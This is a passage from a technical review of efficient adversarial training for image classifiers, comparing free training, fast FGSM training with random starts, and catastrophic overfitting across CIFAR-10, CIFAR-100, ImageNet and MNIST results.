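| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 | 65.28% | 20.64% | 767 |
| Free, m = 6 | – | – | – | 64.87% | 23.68% | 791 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 | 59.27% | 25.15% | 776 |
| PGD-2 | – | – | – | 67.94% | 17.08% | 2,053 |
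| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 | 59.87% | 22.76% | 5,157 |

Up to m = 8, more replays increase robustness and reduce clean accuracy. At m = 10, both are lower than at m = 8 on both datasets. A likely reason is that extra attack steps on the same image help less and less, while the number of separate visits to each image keeps falling.

Shafahi and colleagues claim from these figures that free training gives robustness comparable to PGD training on the two CIFAR sets, which seems fair, though the figures don't justify calling it better. On CIFAR-10, free training at m = 8 is one point ahead of PGD-7 under attack and 1.3 points behind on clean images. The lead under attack is larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 points over five repetitions, but it nearly disappears under a 100-step attack that uses a different loss function, proposed by Carlini and Wagner, where the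 two networks score 46.60% and 46.52%. The lead is also smaller than the effect of changing the set-up. Free training at m = 10 went from 46.31% to 48.03% when Shafahi and colleagues used a slightly deeper network and minibatches of 256 images.

On CIFAR-100, free training at m = 8 beats PGD-7 by more than two points on clean images and three under attack. I would be surprised if the attack caused the difference.

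Balaji and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD at the same fixed limit and reported 25.49% accuracy under a 1,000-step attack. Free training reaches almost exactly the same accuracy, so the PGD-7 baseline of Shafahi and colleagues was probably weak. Robust overfitting late in training may have weakened it.

Free training might also cause gradient masking, because it trains on a crude attack that allows only three possible perturbation values per pixel. Shafahi and colleagues plotted the loss around two test images and found it as smooth as for PGD-7, but two images are weak evidence. Better evidence comes from *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024), in which Cheng, Fu and Farnia attacked free-trained networks with Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, and with perturbations computed on other networks. The free-trained networks held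 up better than PGD-trained ones under both, which would be unlikely if their robustness came from masked gradients.

### Results on ImageNet

The saving matters most on ImageNet, where two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four GPUs in about two days. At a training and test epsilon of 2, the results were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 |
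|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.04% | 0.04% |
| Free, m = 2 | 71.21% | 36.25% |
| Free, m = 4 | 64.45% | 43.40% |
| Free, m = 6 | 60.64% | 41.89% |
| Free, m = 8 | 58.12% | 40.00% |

The best m is now 4, and larger values lower both clean and robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues give the schedule as 92 epochs, which at m = 4 means 23 passes over the data. At m = 8 it would mean fewer than 12, which may be too few for a thousand classes. They reproduced the result by running the public code at m = 4, getting 64.37% accuracy on clean images and 43.28% under a PGD attack with ten restarts.

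At ε = 4, free training can be compared directly with multi-step training, though only with two steps. Free training at m = 4 took 3,016 minutes and reached 60.21% clean accuracy and 31.82% accuracy under PGD-100. PGD-2 training took 10,435 minutes, 3.46 times as long, and reached 64.13% and 36.32%.

On ImageNet, the free-trained network gets an eighth fewer images right under attack than the PGD-2 network. The difference is 4.5 points, or about 2,250 of the 50,000 validation images, though Shafahi and colleagues call the PGD-2 results only slightly better. PGD-2 is also ahead on clean images, so the gap can't be explained by a different tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. PGD-2 is also a weak form of multi-step training. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy under attack was almost six points below that of PGD-7 and 3.6 points below that of free training at m = 4. The abstract claims comparable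 robustness only for the CIFAR sets, and the claim does not hold on ImageNet.

It is harder to say whether free training makes better use of a fixed amount of computing. PGD-2 had 3.46 times the computing time, and the comparison doesn't include a free training run of that length or a PGD-2 run cut to two days. With four GPUs and two days, free training's 31.82% may still be the best result available.

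### The perturbation left over from other images

Step 8 of the algorithm is odd because it starts the attack on one image, perhaps of a ship, from a perturbation computed to make another image, perhaps of a frog, look less like a frog. Shafahi and colleagues describe this as a warm start. Wong and colleagues saw little reason to expect it to be a good one, and guessed that any nonzero starting point would work.

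They tested this on CIFAR-10 with training that takes a single full-size attack step per update. When the perturbation started at zero, the trained network had 0.00% accuracy under a strong PGD attack. Starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.37%, and starting from random noise gave 44.01%. Reusing the previous perturbation was therefore better than starting from zero, but no better than starting from noise.

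Matching the starting perturbation to the image made almost no difference in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which used single-step training on CIFAR-10. One version started from the previous minibatch's perturbation, and the other from the perturbation stored for the same image an epoch earlier. Under AutoAttack, their best checkpoints reached 47.47% and 47.94% accuracy respectively, and their last checkpoints 47.17% and 46.83%. Their method also penalises the network for changing its output between the start and end of the attack step, which may have evened out the results. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) also starts from earlier perturbations, and cites the tendency of adversarial examples to transfer as its inspiration.

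In free training the starting point should matter even less. With steps of size ε, two steps in the same direction take a pixel from one edge of the permitted range to the other, so little of the old perturbation may remain by the third replay. Cheng and colleagues use a version that draws a new random perturbation for each minibatch, and it also trains robust networks. Carrying δ over seems to be more a coding convenience than a reason the method works.

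Keeping each image's own perturbation can replace replay altogether. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, spread the steps of one attack over consecutive epochs. They had found separately that large steps and training on unfinished attacks save computation, and free training also uses both. On CIFAR-10, their method took up to 76% less time than multi-step training and lost less than four points of accuracy.

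### Stability and the gap between training and test images

Free training uses less precise attacks than PGD-7 training but still matched it on CIFAR-10. One proposed explanation is that free training overfits less. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) had argued that, for some min-max problems, updating both sides at once generalises better than solving the inner problem before each outer update. Cheng and colleagues applied this idea to free training.

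Their argument uses algorithmic stability. A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training image hardly changes the loss of the finished network on any image, and a stable algorithm cannot have a large gap between its training loss and its loss on new images. For T weight updates and n training images, their upper bounds on this gap grow, apart from constants, as

multi-step: (T/n)^a  free: T^b / n

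where a and b lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a larger dataset doubles both n and T. The multi-step bound stays the same, while the free bound with b = 0.5 falls by about 30%.

The difference comes from how the proof treats the attack. The proof compares two training runs whose data differ in one image, so their weights differ slightly. A perfect attacker might choose completely different perturbations for the two networks on every image, and the proof has to allow for this at each update. In free training, both runs start a minibatch from the same random perturbation and take a few limited steps, so the difference between their perturbations is limited by the difference in their weights and the effect of the replaced image.

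This supports shared passes less than it seems to. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound of the same form for fast training, even though fast training computes its attack before updating the weights. The multi-step bound is higher because it assumes a perfect attack, but real PGD-7 also takes a limited number of steps from a random start. The proofs also assume a smooth loss, shrinking learning rates and a different norm for the perturbation. The researchers acknowledge that a lower upper bound does not guarantee a smaller gap.

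They measured smaller gaps. The table gives accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 for a ResNet-18 after 200 epochs, counting each replay as an epoch.

| Training | CIFAR-10, training images | CIFAR-10, test images | CIFAR-100, training images | CIFAR-100, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 96.0% | 20.3% |
| Free, m = 2 | 37.9% | 28.2% | 36.9% | 15.0% |
| Free, m = 4 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 52.9% | 22.4% |
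| Free, m = 8 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 36.7% | 24.9% |
| Free, m = 10 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 32.2% | 24.5% |

At m = 8 on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy is 7 points, compared with 51 for PGD-10, and test accuracy is 4.5 points higher. A small gap can also mean that the network does badly on both sets of images, as it does at m = 2, where the gap is under ten points. Cheng and colleagues also built a free version of TRADES, which cut the CIFAR-10 gap from 35.3 to 11.4 points. The gap shrank because accuracy on the training images fell, while test accuracy slipped only from 50.4% to 49.8%.

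The PGD-10 network in the table had also trained for 200 epochs without early stopping. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy from a ResNet-18, well above any free-trained network here, although the test attacks may differ. Wong and colleagues used short schedules for both methods and also found PGD more accurate, with 50.69% for PGD-7 and 46.18% for free training.

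## Fast adversarial training with one step from a random start

Wong and colleagues proposed fast adversarial training in 2020. It makes two passes over each minibatch, one to compute a single FGSM step and one to update the weights, and unlike free training, it does not replay the minibatch. Training on FGSM images was one of the oldest forms of adversarial training, and by 2020 researchers had long dismissed it as ineffective.

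### Why researchers had given up on single-step training

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on images altered by one sign step towards the class the network rated least likely. At a test epsilon of 8, the classifier was correct on 74.5% of images under the same one-step attack, close to its 77.6% on unaltered images. When the attack took several small steps towards the least likely class instead, accuracy fell to 3.0%. A network trained without adversarial images scored 1.8% under this multi-step attack, so the one-step training added almost no robustness against it.

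FGSM has a further problem as a training attack, because it computes the perturbation from the correct label and a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking, and it can produce misleadingly high accuracy on FGSM images. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images at ε = 8. Its accuracy was 55.2% on unaltered test images, 99.1% on those altered by FGSM, and 0.0% on those altered by PGD-7.

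Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues gave a more general explanation in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). A network can reach a low loss on single-step attacks either by resisting every permitted perturbation or by having a loss surface so sharply curved near each image that the gradient sends the attack in a poor direction. The training loss is low in both cases, so the objective doesn't favour real robustness.

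They tested this on the ImageNet network from 2016. At ε = 16, the one-step attack left it with 73.4% accuracy. When they moved every pixel value by 8 in a random direction before computing the gradient, accuracy fell to 35.2%, even though only 8 units remained for the gradient step. The random move apparently took the image out of the small region where the gradient was misleading.

R+FGSM, the FGSM version of this attack, also looked like a way to train with little computation. Tramèr and colleagues used it to train a network on MNIST, which scored over 90% on R+FGSM images but only 18.0% under PGD-20. Mądry and colleagues likewise found that FGSM training gave no robustness to PGD at large ε. They considered it reasonable at small ε, because the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar perturbations.

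Results from Wang and Zhang had already suggested that a random start could make FGSM training work. When they added one to their FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-7 rose from 0.0% to 48.0%, and the network scored 42.9% under PGD-20. Both scores were within three points of the original PGD-7 network's. In another experiment, they trained with two PGD steps of size 8 instead of seven steps of size 2 and lost only about one point under PGD-20. But they used the random-start run mainly as a comparison for a more elaborate method that also altered the labels, and Wong and colleagues cite the preprint only for the result about fewer, larger steps.

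### The algorithm

One iteration of fast training goes as follows.

1. Take a minibatch of images x with their labels.
2. For every pixel value, draw a starting change δ uniformly between −ε and ε.
3. Run one forward and backward pass on x + δ to get the gradient for the images.
4. Add α · sign(image gradient) to δ, with α = 1.25ε, and clip every value of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Run a second forward and backward pass on the new x + δ to get the gradient for the weights, and update the weights once.

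Training then discards δ. At ε = 8 the step size α is 10, larger than the limit itself.

Suppose a pixel value is 100 and its gradient is positive, so brightening it raises the loss. If the random draw is −5, the first pass uses 95. The step of 10 takes the change to +5, and the network trains on 105, three units below the limit of 108. If the draw is +3, the step takes the change to +13, clipping reduces it to +8, and the network trains on 108. The value reaches the limit whenever the draw is −2 or higher, which happens 62.5% of the time. Otherwise it ends between 102 and 108.

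FGSM from a zero start ends at 92 or 108 unless the gradient is exactly zero. The same is true of a random start followed by a step of 16, because 16 is the full width of the permitted range. R+FGSM, as Tramèr and colleagues defined it, starts at 96 or 104 and takes a step of 4, so it can only end at 92, 100 or 108.

The second pass means that an epoch of fast training takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 that is 782 forward-backward passes, a quarter of what PGD-7 needs. The measured times agree closely with this count. Wong and colleagues reported 25.4 seconds per epoch for fast training, 104.9 for PGD-7 and 13.1 for free training, counting each replay as an epoch.

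### Which parts of the recipe matter

Wong and colleagues compared starting perturbations and step sizes on CIFAR-10, all at ε = 8. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small residual network, for up to 30 epochs and averaged three runs of each version. They tested the trained networks against PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Start | Step size | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
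| Zero | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Zero, stopped early | 8 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Previous minibatch's perturbation | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random, stopped early | 16 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

The two versions at 0.00% had learned some robustness and then abruptly lost it, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure, because it is as good in these networks as in the robust ones. Early stopping recovers part of the robustness. It periodically runs a five-step PGD attack on one training minibatch and ends training when accuracy under the attack suddenly drops. Clean accuracy is then about fifteen points lower, because training ends before the network has finished learning.

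The recommended step size is only slightly below the sizes that make training collapse. In tests of steps from 1 to 16, attacked accuracy rose up to a step of 10, and every step above 11 ended in collapse. Wong and colleagues compared the step sizes on test images, so the two-point gain from raising the step from 8 to 10 may be slightly overstated. The safe multiple of ε also depends on ε. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found that a step of 1.25ε worked up to ε = 9 but gave 0% attacked accuracy at ε = 10.

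On MNIST, Wong and colleagues looked for the reason why R+FGSM training had failed. They trained at ε = 0.3 with ten random seeds per version:

| Start | Step size | Attacked accuracy, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.15 (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 34.58 ± 36.06% |
| ±0.15 | 0.30 | 26.53 ± 32.48% |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 72.92 ± 10.40% |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 86.21 ± 0.75% |

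The uniform start matters most, and the larger step helps only in combination with it. The results in the first two rows vary widely because R+FGSM worked quite well with some seeds and failed with others. The single network that Tramèr and colleagues reported at 18.0% could therefore have come from a seed with which the method failed.

Wong and colleagues thought a uniform start helps because the network trains on perturbations from the whole permitted range, including values between 0 and ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by changing PGD-10 training so that every pixel's final perturbation was −ε or ε. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD-10, so training on values inside the range does not seem necessary.

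They propose that the random start helps by making the perturbation smaller. For a uniform start and a step of α up to 2ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

At ε = 8, this gives 6.5 for a step of 8, 7.1 for a step of 10 and the full 8 for a step of 16. A zero start with a step of 8 also gives 8. These values fit the CIFAR-10 ablation, where both versions with a value of 8 collapsed and those with 6.5 and 7.1 did not.

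If size is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of about 7 and no random start should do equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks that way and got 45.35% attacked accuracy, compared with 45.60% for a random start with a step of 10 and 36.35% for plain FGSM with a step of 8. All three versions used early stopping. A random start is therefore one way to make single-step training work at ε = 8, but a slightly smaller step without one works about as well.

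### Separating the method from the schedule

The best-known result for fast training is a robust CIFAR-10 classifier trained in six minutes. When Wong and colleagues reran the public code for the older methods on their own hardware, PGD-7 took 4,966 minutes and free training took 674. That makes fast training 783 times as fast as PGD-7 and 106 times as fast as free training. Most of the speedup comes from general techniques for training networks quickly, which they took from DAWNBench, a competition in the speed and cost of training.

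A cyclic learning rate rises linearly from zero to a maximum halfway through training, then falls back to zero by the end. Ordinary training with this schedule can reach standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The maximum should be as large as possible without making the training loss diverge. Wong and colleagues tuned it for each method and arrived at 0.2 for fast training and PGD-7, but only 0.04 for free training.

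Mixed precision does much of the arithmetic with numbers half as long as usual. This saves memory and is faster on recent graphics processors, which have special circuits for such calculations. On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues also changed the image size during training, starting with large batches of small images and ending with small batches of large ones, which made the early epochs faster. In single precision, an epoch took 23 minutes in the first phase, 66 in the second and 114 in the third.

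"Fast is better than free" compares the three methods fairly by training the same network with the cyclic schedule and mixed precision for each. It then finds the fewest epochs each method needs to reach 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Epochs | Passes per image | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 15 | 30 | 6.34 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 80 | 17.44 |
| PGD-7 | 10 | 80 | 17.49 |

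Fast training is still the quickest, but only by a factor of 2.8. PGD-7 became 284 times faster because it needed 10 epochs instead of 205 and each epoch took 105 seconds instead of 1,456. The shorter epochs come partly from mixed precision and partly from a smaller network than the one Mądry and colleagues used. Stopping at the first schedule that reached 45% also makes the new times look better.

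With the cyclic schedule, free training no longer has any advantage over PGD-7, since both need 80 passes per image. PGD-7 makes 10 weight updates per image with eight passes each, while free training makes 80 updates with one pass each. The schedule reduces the number of updates a network needs, which helps most when each update takes many passes, and Wong and colleagues found that free training benefited least from it.

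### Whether fast training is as effective as PGD

Wong and colleagues claim that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Their evidence includes the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD-7, which fast training matched with 46.06% under a stronger test attack. But the older figure came from a different network and schedule. With the accelerations, PGD-7 does considerably better:

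| Training | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, step 10 | 30 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| Free, m = 8 | 96 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.91 |
| PGD-7 | 40 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.80 |

PGD-7 is 4.6 points ahead of fast training under attack and 1.4 points behind on clean images. The two methods might just balance clean and robust accuracy differently, but losing 4.6 points of robust accuracy to gain 1.4 points of clean accuracy would be a poor tradeoff. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found almost the same gap under attack with five seeds per method, 45.60% for fast training and 50.48% for PGD-10. The standard deviations were about 0.2 points, so chance does not explain the gap. Under these conditions the claim is wrong, and the experiments by Wong and colleagues already showed this.

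The timings use a target of 45%, which hides this difference because it is just below the best result for fast training and well below what PGD-7 can reach. If the target had been 48%, none of the fast runs in the ablation would have met it.

In these results, fast training reaches about nine-tenths of PGD-7's accuracy under attack in less than a fifth of the time. That suits someone who wants to try many designs quickly, but not someone who needs a single network to be as robust as possible. Fast training also matches free training's accuracy under attack, with 5.4 points more clean accuracy and a shorter run. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) later reran the methods under shared conditions and reported accuracy under AutoAttack of 43.09% for fast training and 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging.

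### ImageNet

Wong and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four GPUs and compared it with free training at m = 4. They again tested with PGD using ten restarts, at the same ε as in training.

| ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fast | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.14 |
| 2 | Free, m = 4 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.20 |
| 4 | Fast | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.14 |
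| 4 | Free, m = 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.20 |

Wong and colleagues describe the levels of robustness as similar, which is fair for attacked accuracy. On clean images, fast training is less accurate than free training by 3.5 points at ε = 2 and 5.0 points at ε = 4, or about 1,700 and 2,500 of the 50,000 validation images. At ε = 4, free training takes longer but produces a network that is more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

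The training times in the table also use different precisions. Fast training took 12.14 hours in mixed precision, and free training took 52.20 hours in single precision, a ratio of 4.3. Fast training takes 14.59 hours in single precision, and free training takes 38.76 hours in mixed precision. At equal precision, fast training is therefore 3.2 times as fast in mixed precision and 3.6 times as fast in single precision.

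Even then, only fast training had the cyclic schedule and the changing image sizes. When Wong and colleagues used free training with the same accelerations, at m = 3 and ε = 4, its best attacked accuracy after 15 epochs was 22.25%. With 30 epochs, which took as much computation as 15 epochs of fast training, it reached 27.81%, still 2.4 points below fast training. They caution that they had not tuned the schedule for free training, and that more epochs might have closed the gap. So free training's better result at ε = 4 seems to depend on its long schedule, and this comparison did not test fast training on an equally long one.

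Wong and colleagues did not train an ImageNet network with PGD, so the nearest comparison is the PGD-2 network that Shafahi and colleagues trained at ε = 4 with the same architecture. The fast network's accuracy is almost nine points lower on clean images and six points lower under attack. Small differences in the test attack are unlikely to explain this gap, since going from one restart to ten changed the fast network's accuracy by only 0.1 points. But PGD-2 training took 174 hours, about fourteen times as long as fast training.

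### Exact verification of small MNIST networks

Because single-step training had failed before, one could suspect that fast training only hides harmful perturbations from PGD. Exact verification with mixed-integer linear programming can settle this for a very small network because, unlike PGD, it does not follow gradients. Each unit in such a network either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. For any fixed choice of which units output zero, the network is a linear function, and the most damaging perturbation is easy to find. A solver works through the possible choices, discarding whole groups at once, until it finds a perturbation within ε that changes the answer or proves that none exists.

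Wong and colleagues verified both the small PGD-trained MNIST network mentioned earlier and a fast-trained network of the same design. Each has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a layer of 100 units.

| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Exact, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-40 | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| Fast | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

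At ε = 0.1, the PGD attack overestimates the fast network's robust accuracy by 0.7 points, slightly less than it does for the PGD-trained network. Fast training therefore produced real robustness here, and it did not make adversarial perturbations harder for PGD to find than multi-step training did. No attack at that ε can reduce either network's accuracy below the exact value.

The proof covers perturbations only up to 0.1, a third of the training limit. At the full 0.3, where exact verification was infeasible, the fast network is 1.1 points less accurate under a PGD attack. A network could be robust up to 0.1 and still have undetected weaknesses at larger perturbations, where a single step is also least accurate. Exact verification was also infeasible for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

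MNIST is also an unusually easy test. Tramèr and colleagues point out that turning every pixel black or white removes most perturbations of this kind, and makes a network about as robust as adversarial training does. This does not work on colour photographs. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the evidence that fast training works is their accuracy under PGD with many steps and restarts, and later under AutoAttack. Accuracy under these attacks is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

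## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

When fast training's step size exceeded 11 at ε = 8, the network lost nearly all its accuracy under multi-step attacks. This catastrophic overfitting isn't visible in accuracy against the training attack, a single FGSM step, because that accuracy stays high and often rises.

### How to recognise a collapse

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, defines catastrophic overfitting by three conditions on held-out images. Accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch, it stays below 10% for the next three epochs, and accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%. The last condition excludes networks that have broken down entirely, since their accuracy under FGSM would be low too.

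The gradual robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described does not meet the first condition. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with a multi-step attack. At ε = 8, attacked accuracy peaked at 47.8% and ended at 42.5%. When they switched to single-step training, attacked accuracy fell to near zero.

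As the training ε grows, catastrophic overfitting becomes more likely, but the gradual decline shrinks, from 5.3 points at ε = 8 to 4.6 at ε = 12 and 3.2 at ε = 16. Preventing one problem also doesn't prevent the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that single-step training with a penalty against catastrophic overfitting still lost a little robustness when run for more than 30 epochs.

Some researchers nevertheless suspect a common cause. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) argues that networks memorise particular training patterns too strongly in both cases, and in ordinary overfitting. Wei and colleagues point to features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Their score for how much a network relies on shared features fell from 25.6 to 9.0 during gradual overfitting, and a collapsed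 network scored 2.1. But they calculate this score on attacked images, and a collapsed network misclassifies nearly all of them, so its low score could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

### One collapse in detail

Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8, and three runs with different random seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In a log with one entry per epoch, accuracy under PGD-10 drops from 45% to 0.5% with no consistent warning. Pan therefore saved the weights every 100 updates:

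| | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 updates later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Before the collapse, a single step moved the image in much the same direction as PGD did. Afterwards, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, and the training attack had become almost harmless. The network was then in effect training on ordinary images, which would explain why clean accuracy rose.

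Some multi-step attacks also fail to reveal the collapse. While accuracy under PGD-10 was falling, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with a step size of 2 rose to 86%. Anyone monitoring the run with that attack would have thought the network was becoming more robust. This is gradient masking, so the monitoring attack needs enough steps to get past the misleading gradients.

The steep part of the collapse lasted only 75 updates, measured with checkpoints every 25 updates. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 updates before PGD-10 accuracy dropped, so it gave some warning. The difference between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a poor warning sign, because gaps of 15 points also occur in healthy runs.

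*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a warning signal that takes almost no extra computation. Single-step training already computes the image gradient at the start of the attack step, and the backward pass for the weight update can also give the image gradient at the end of the step, as in free training. The signal is the cosine between these two gradients, which is close to 1 if the loss is nearly linear along the step. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall at update 3,775, about 50 updates before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged.

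Images lose robustness at different times. Pan followed 1,000 held-out images and found that 16% of the initially robust ones failed at least 100 updates before the median image. These early failures tended to have a smaller margin (the correct class's raw output score minus the highest score of any other class), with a median of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the others. Images lost robustness in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

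### The failure of the linear approximation

Wong and colleagues credited the random start with adding perturbation values between −ε and ε, but PGD-10 training worked just as well without those values. That experiment differs from FGSM training in the number of steps the attack takes to find its perturbation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the failure to the approximation behind FGSM. A more accurate formula for the loss adds a second term:

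L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (gradient · δ) + (curvature term in δ²)

FGSM maximises only the linear term, which grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, while the curvature term grows with its square. The lemma that a random start shortens the average perturbation therefore explains why a random start helps, since a shorter perturbation keeps the curvature term smaller.

They measure how close the loss is to linear with a quantity called gradient alignment:

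average of cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image and η (eta, here a random perturbation) has values drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. If the loss is linear throughout the permitted range, the gradient is the same everywhere, alignment is 1, and FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation exactly.

In their ResNet-18 run at ε = 8, the collapse happened around epoch 23. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single-step attack was nearly as strong as PGD.

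In a much smaller network, the curvature can come largely from a single filter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters at ε = 10, and it collapsed too. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify any such filter in deep networks, where the change may be more widely spread. When Pan restored the layers that had changed most in a collapsed ResNet-18, about a fifth of the total, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network.

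The account also explains why collapses come late. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that alignment is at least 0.5 for any ε in a wide single-layer network with random starting weights, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85. Single-step attacks therefore work well at first and fail only after training has created enough curvature.

Their own measurements do not show whether alignment or robustness fell first, because both fell in the same epoch. Later measurements at finer intervals support their order of events, since the attack directions or gradients diverged before accuracy under PGD fell. Their account explains how the attack fails, but not why training moves towards a sharply curved loss. Tramèr and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that training does this because such a surface also gives a low loss on single-step attacks.

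### Overfitting to one perturbation size

Teymourian and colleagues looked more closely at the shape of that curved surface. They took a network that had collapsed in training at ε = 8 and measured its accuracy under FGSM steps of other sizes, including negative ones, which move the image against the sign of the gradient. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2 and −6 but was high at 6 and −2.

A network that resists a step of 6 but fails at a step of 2 has not learned to resist all perturbations up to its training limit. An attacker could make it misclassify many images by taking a smaller step in the direction used for training. True robust accuracy cannot rise as ε increases, because a larger limit only adds perturbations for the attacker to choose from.

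In epsilon overfitting, the network learns to classify correctly around the original image and a point a fixed distance away, where the training examples land, but a region of errors forms between them. This is thought to happen when the perturbations are fairly large and vary too little in size or direction.

Lin describes a related process in which, near the onset of a collapse, some attack steps produce images with a lower loss than the unaltered originals, although the attack is meant to raise the loss. Training on these "abnormal" examples further distorts the boundary between classes and produces more such examples. Lin found that suppressing them can prevent the collapse.

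The plot is good evidence about the state of a collapsed network, but weaker evidence about the cause. FGSM with a fixed step of 7 matched fast training without any variety, and PGD-10 with every pixel fixed at −ε or ε did not collapse. Teymourian and colleagues could reply that a step of 7 is small enough and that PGD varies its direction more. Their explanation would then depend on the step's size and the quality of its direction, which is close to the linear approximation account.

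In their own experiments on the PathMNIST medical images, variety also mattered less than the theory suggests. Their training method, SORA, chooses the step size from the curvature of the loss and then draws a random step for each pixel value. Removing the random draws lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the curvature-based choice lowered it to 17.23%.

### Weights that drift while the training loss stays level

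An attack that no longer works may explain why the network fails, but not why training doesn't return it to the robust weights it had an epoch before. Pan argues that the training loss barely pushes the network back toward those weights.

The evidence compares two sets of weights from the same run. One is the current weights w. The other is the running average w̄ used in weight averaging, which each update changes slightly:

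w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

This average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates. Throughout the collapse described above, the averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

w(t) = w̄ + t · (w − w̄), with t from 0 to 1

At each point on the line, Pan recomputed the training attack and measured the training loss and the accuracy under PGD-10. For six pairs of weights saved after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69–77% along the line, mostly in its later part. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end than at the start. Pan concludes that random variation in the updates carries the weights away from the robust region, and that minimizing the training loss does not bring them back.

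A variation of 7.5% may be substantial. Pan trained with label smoothing, which sets a target probability below 100% for the correct class. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.4, the loss can't go below about 1.4, while a network that ignores its input has a loss of 2.3. If the plotted loss includes the smoothing, a band of 7.5% either way covers about a third of the range between those values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw a jump in FGSM accuracy, which suggests that a collapse can make the training task much easier.

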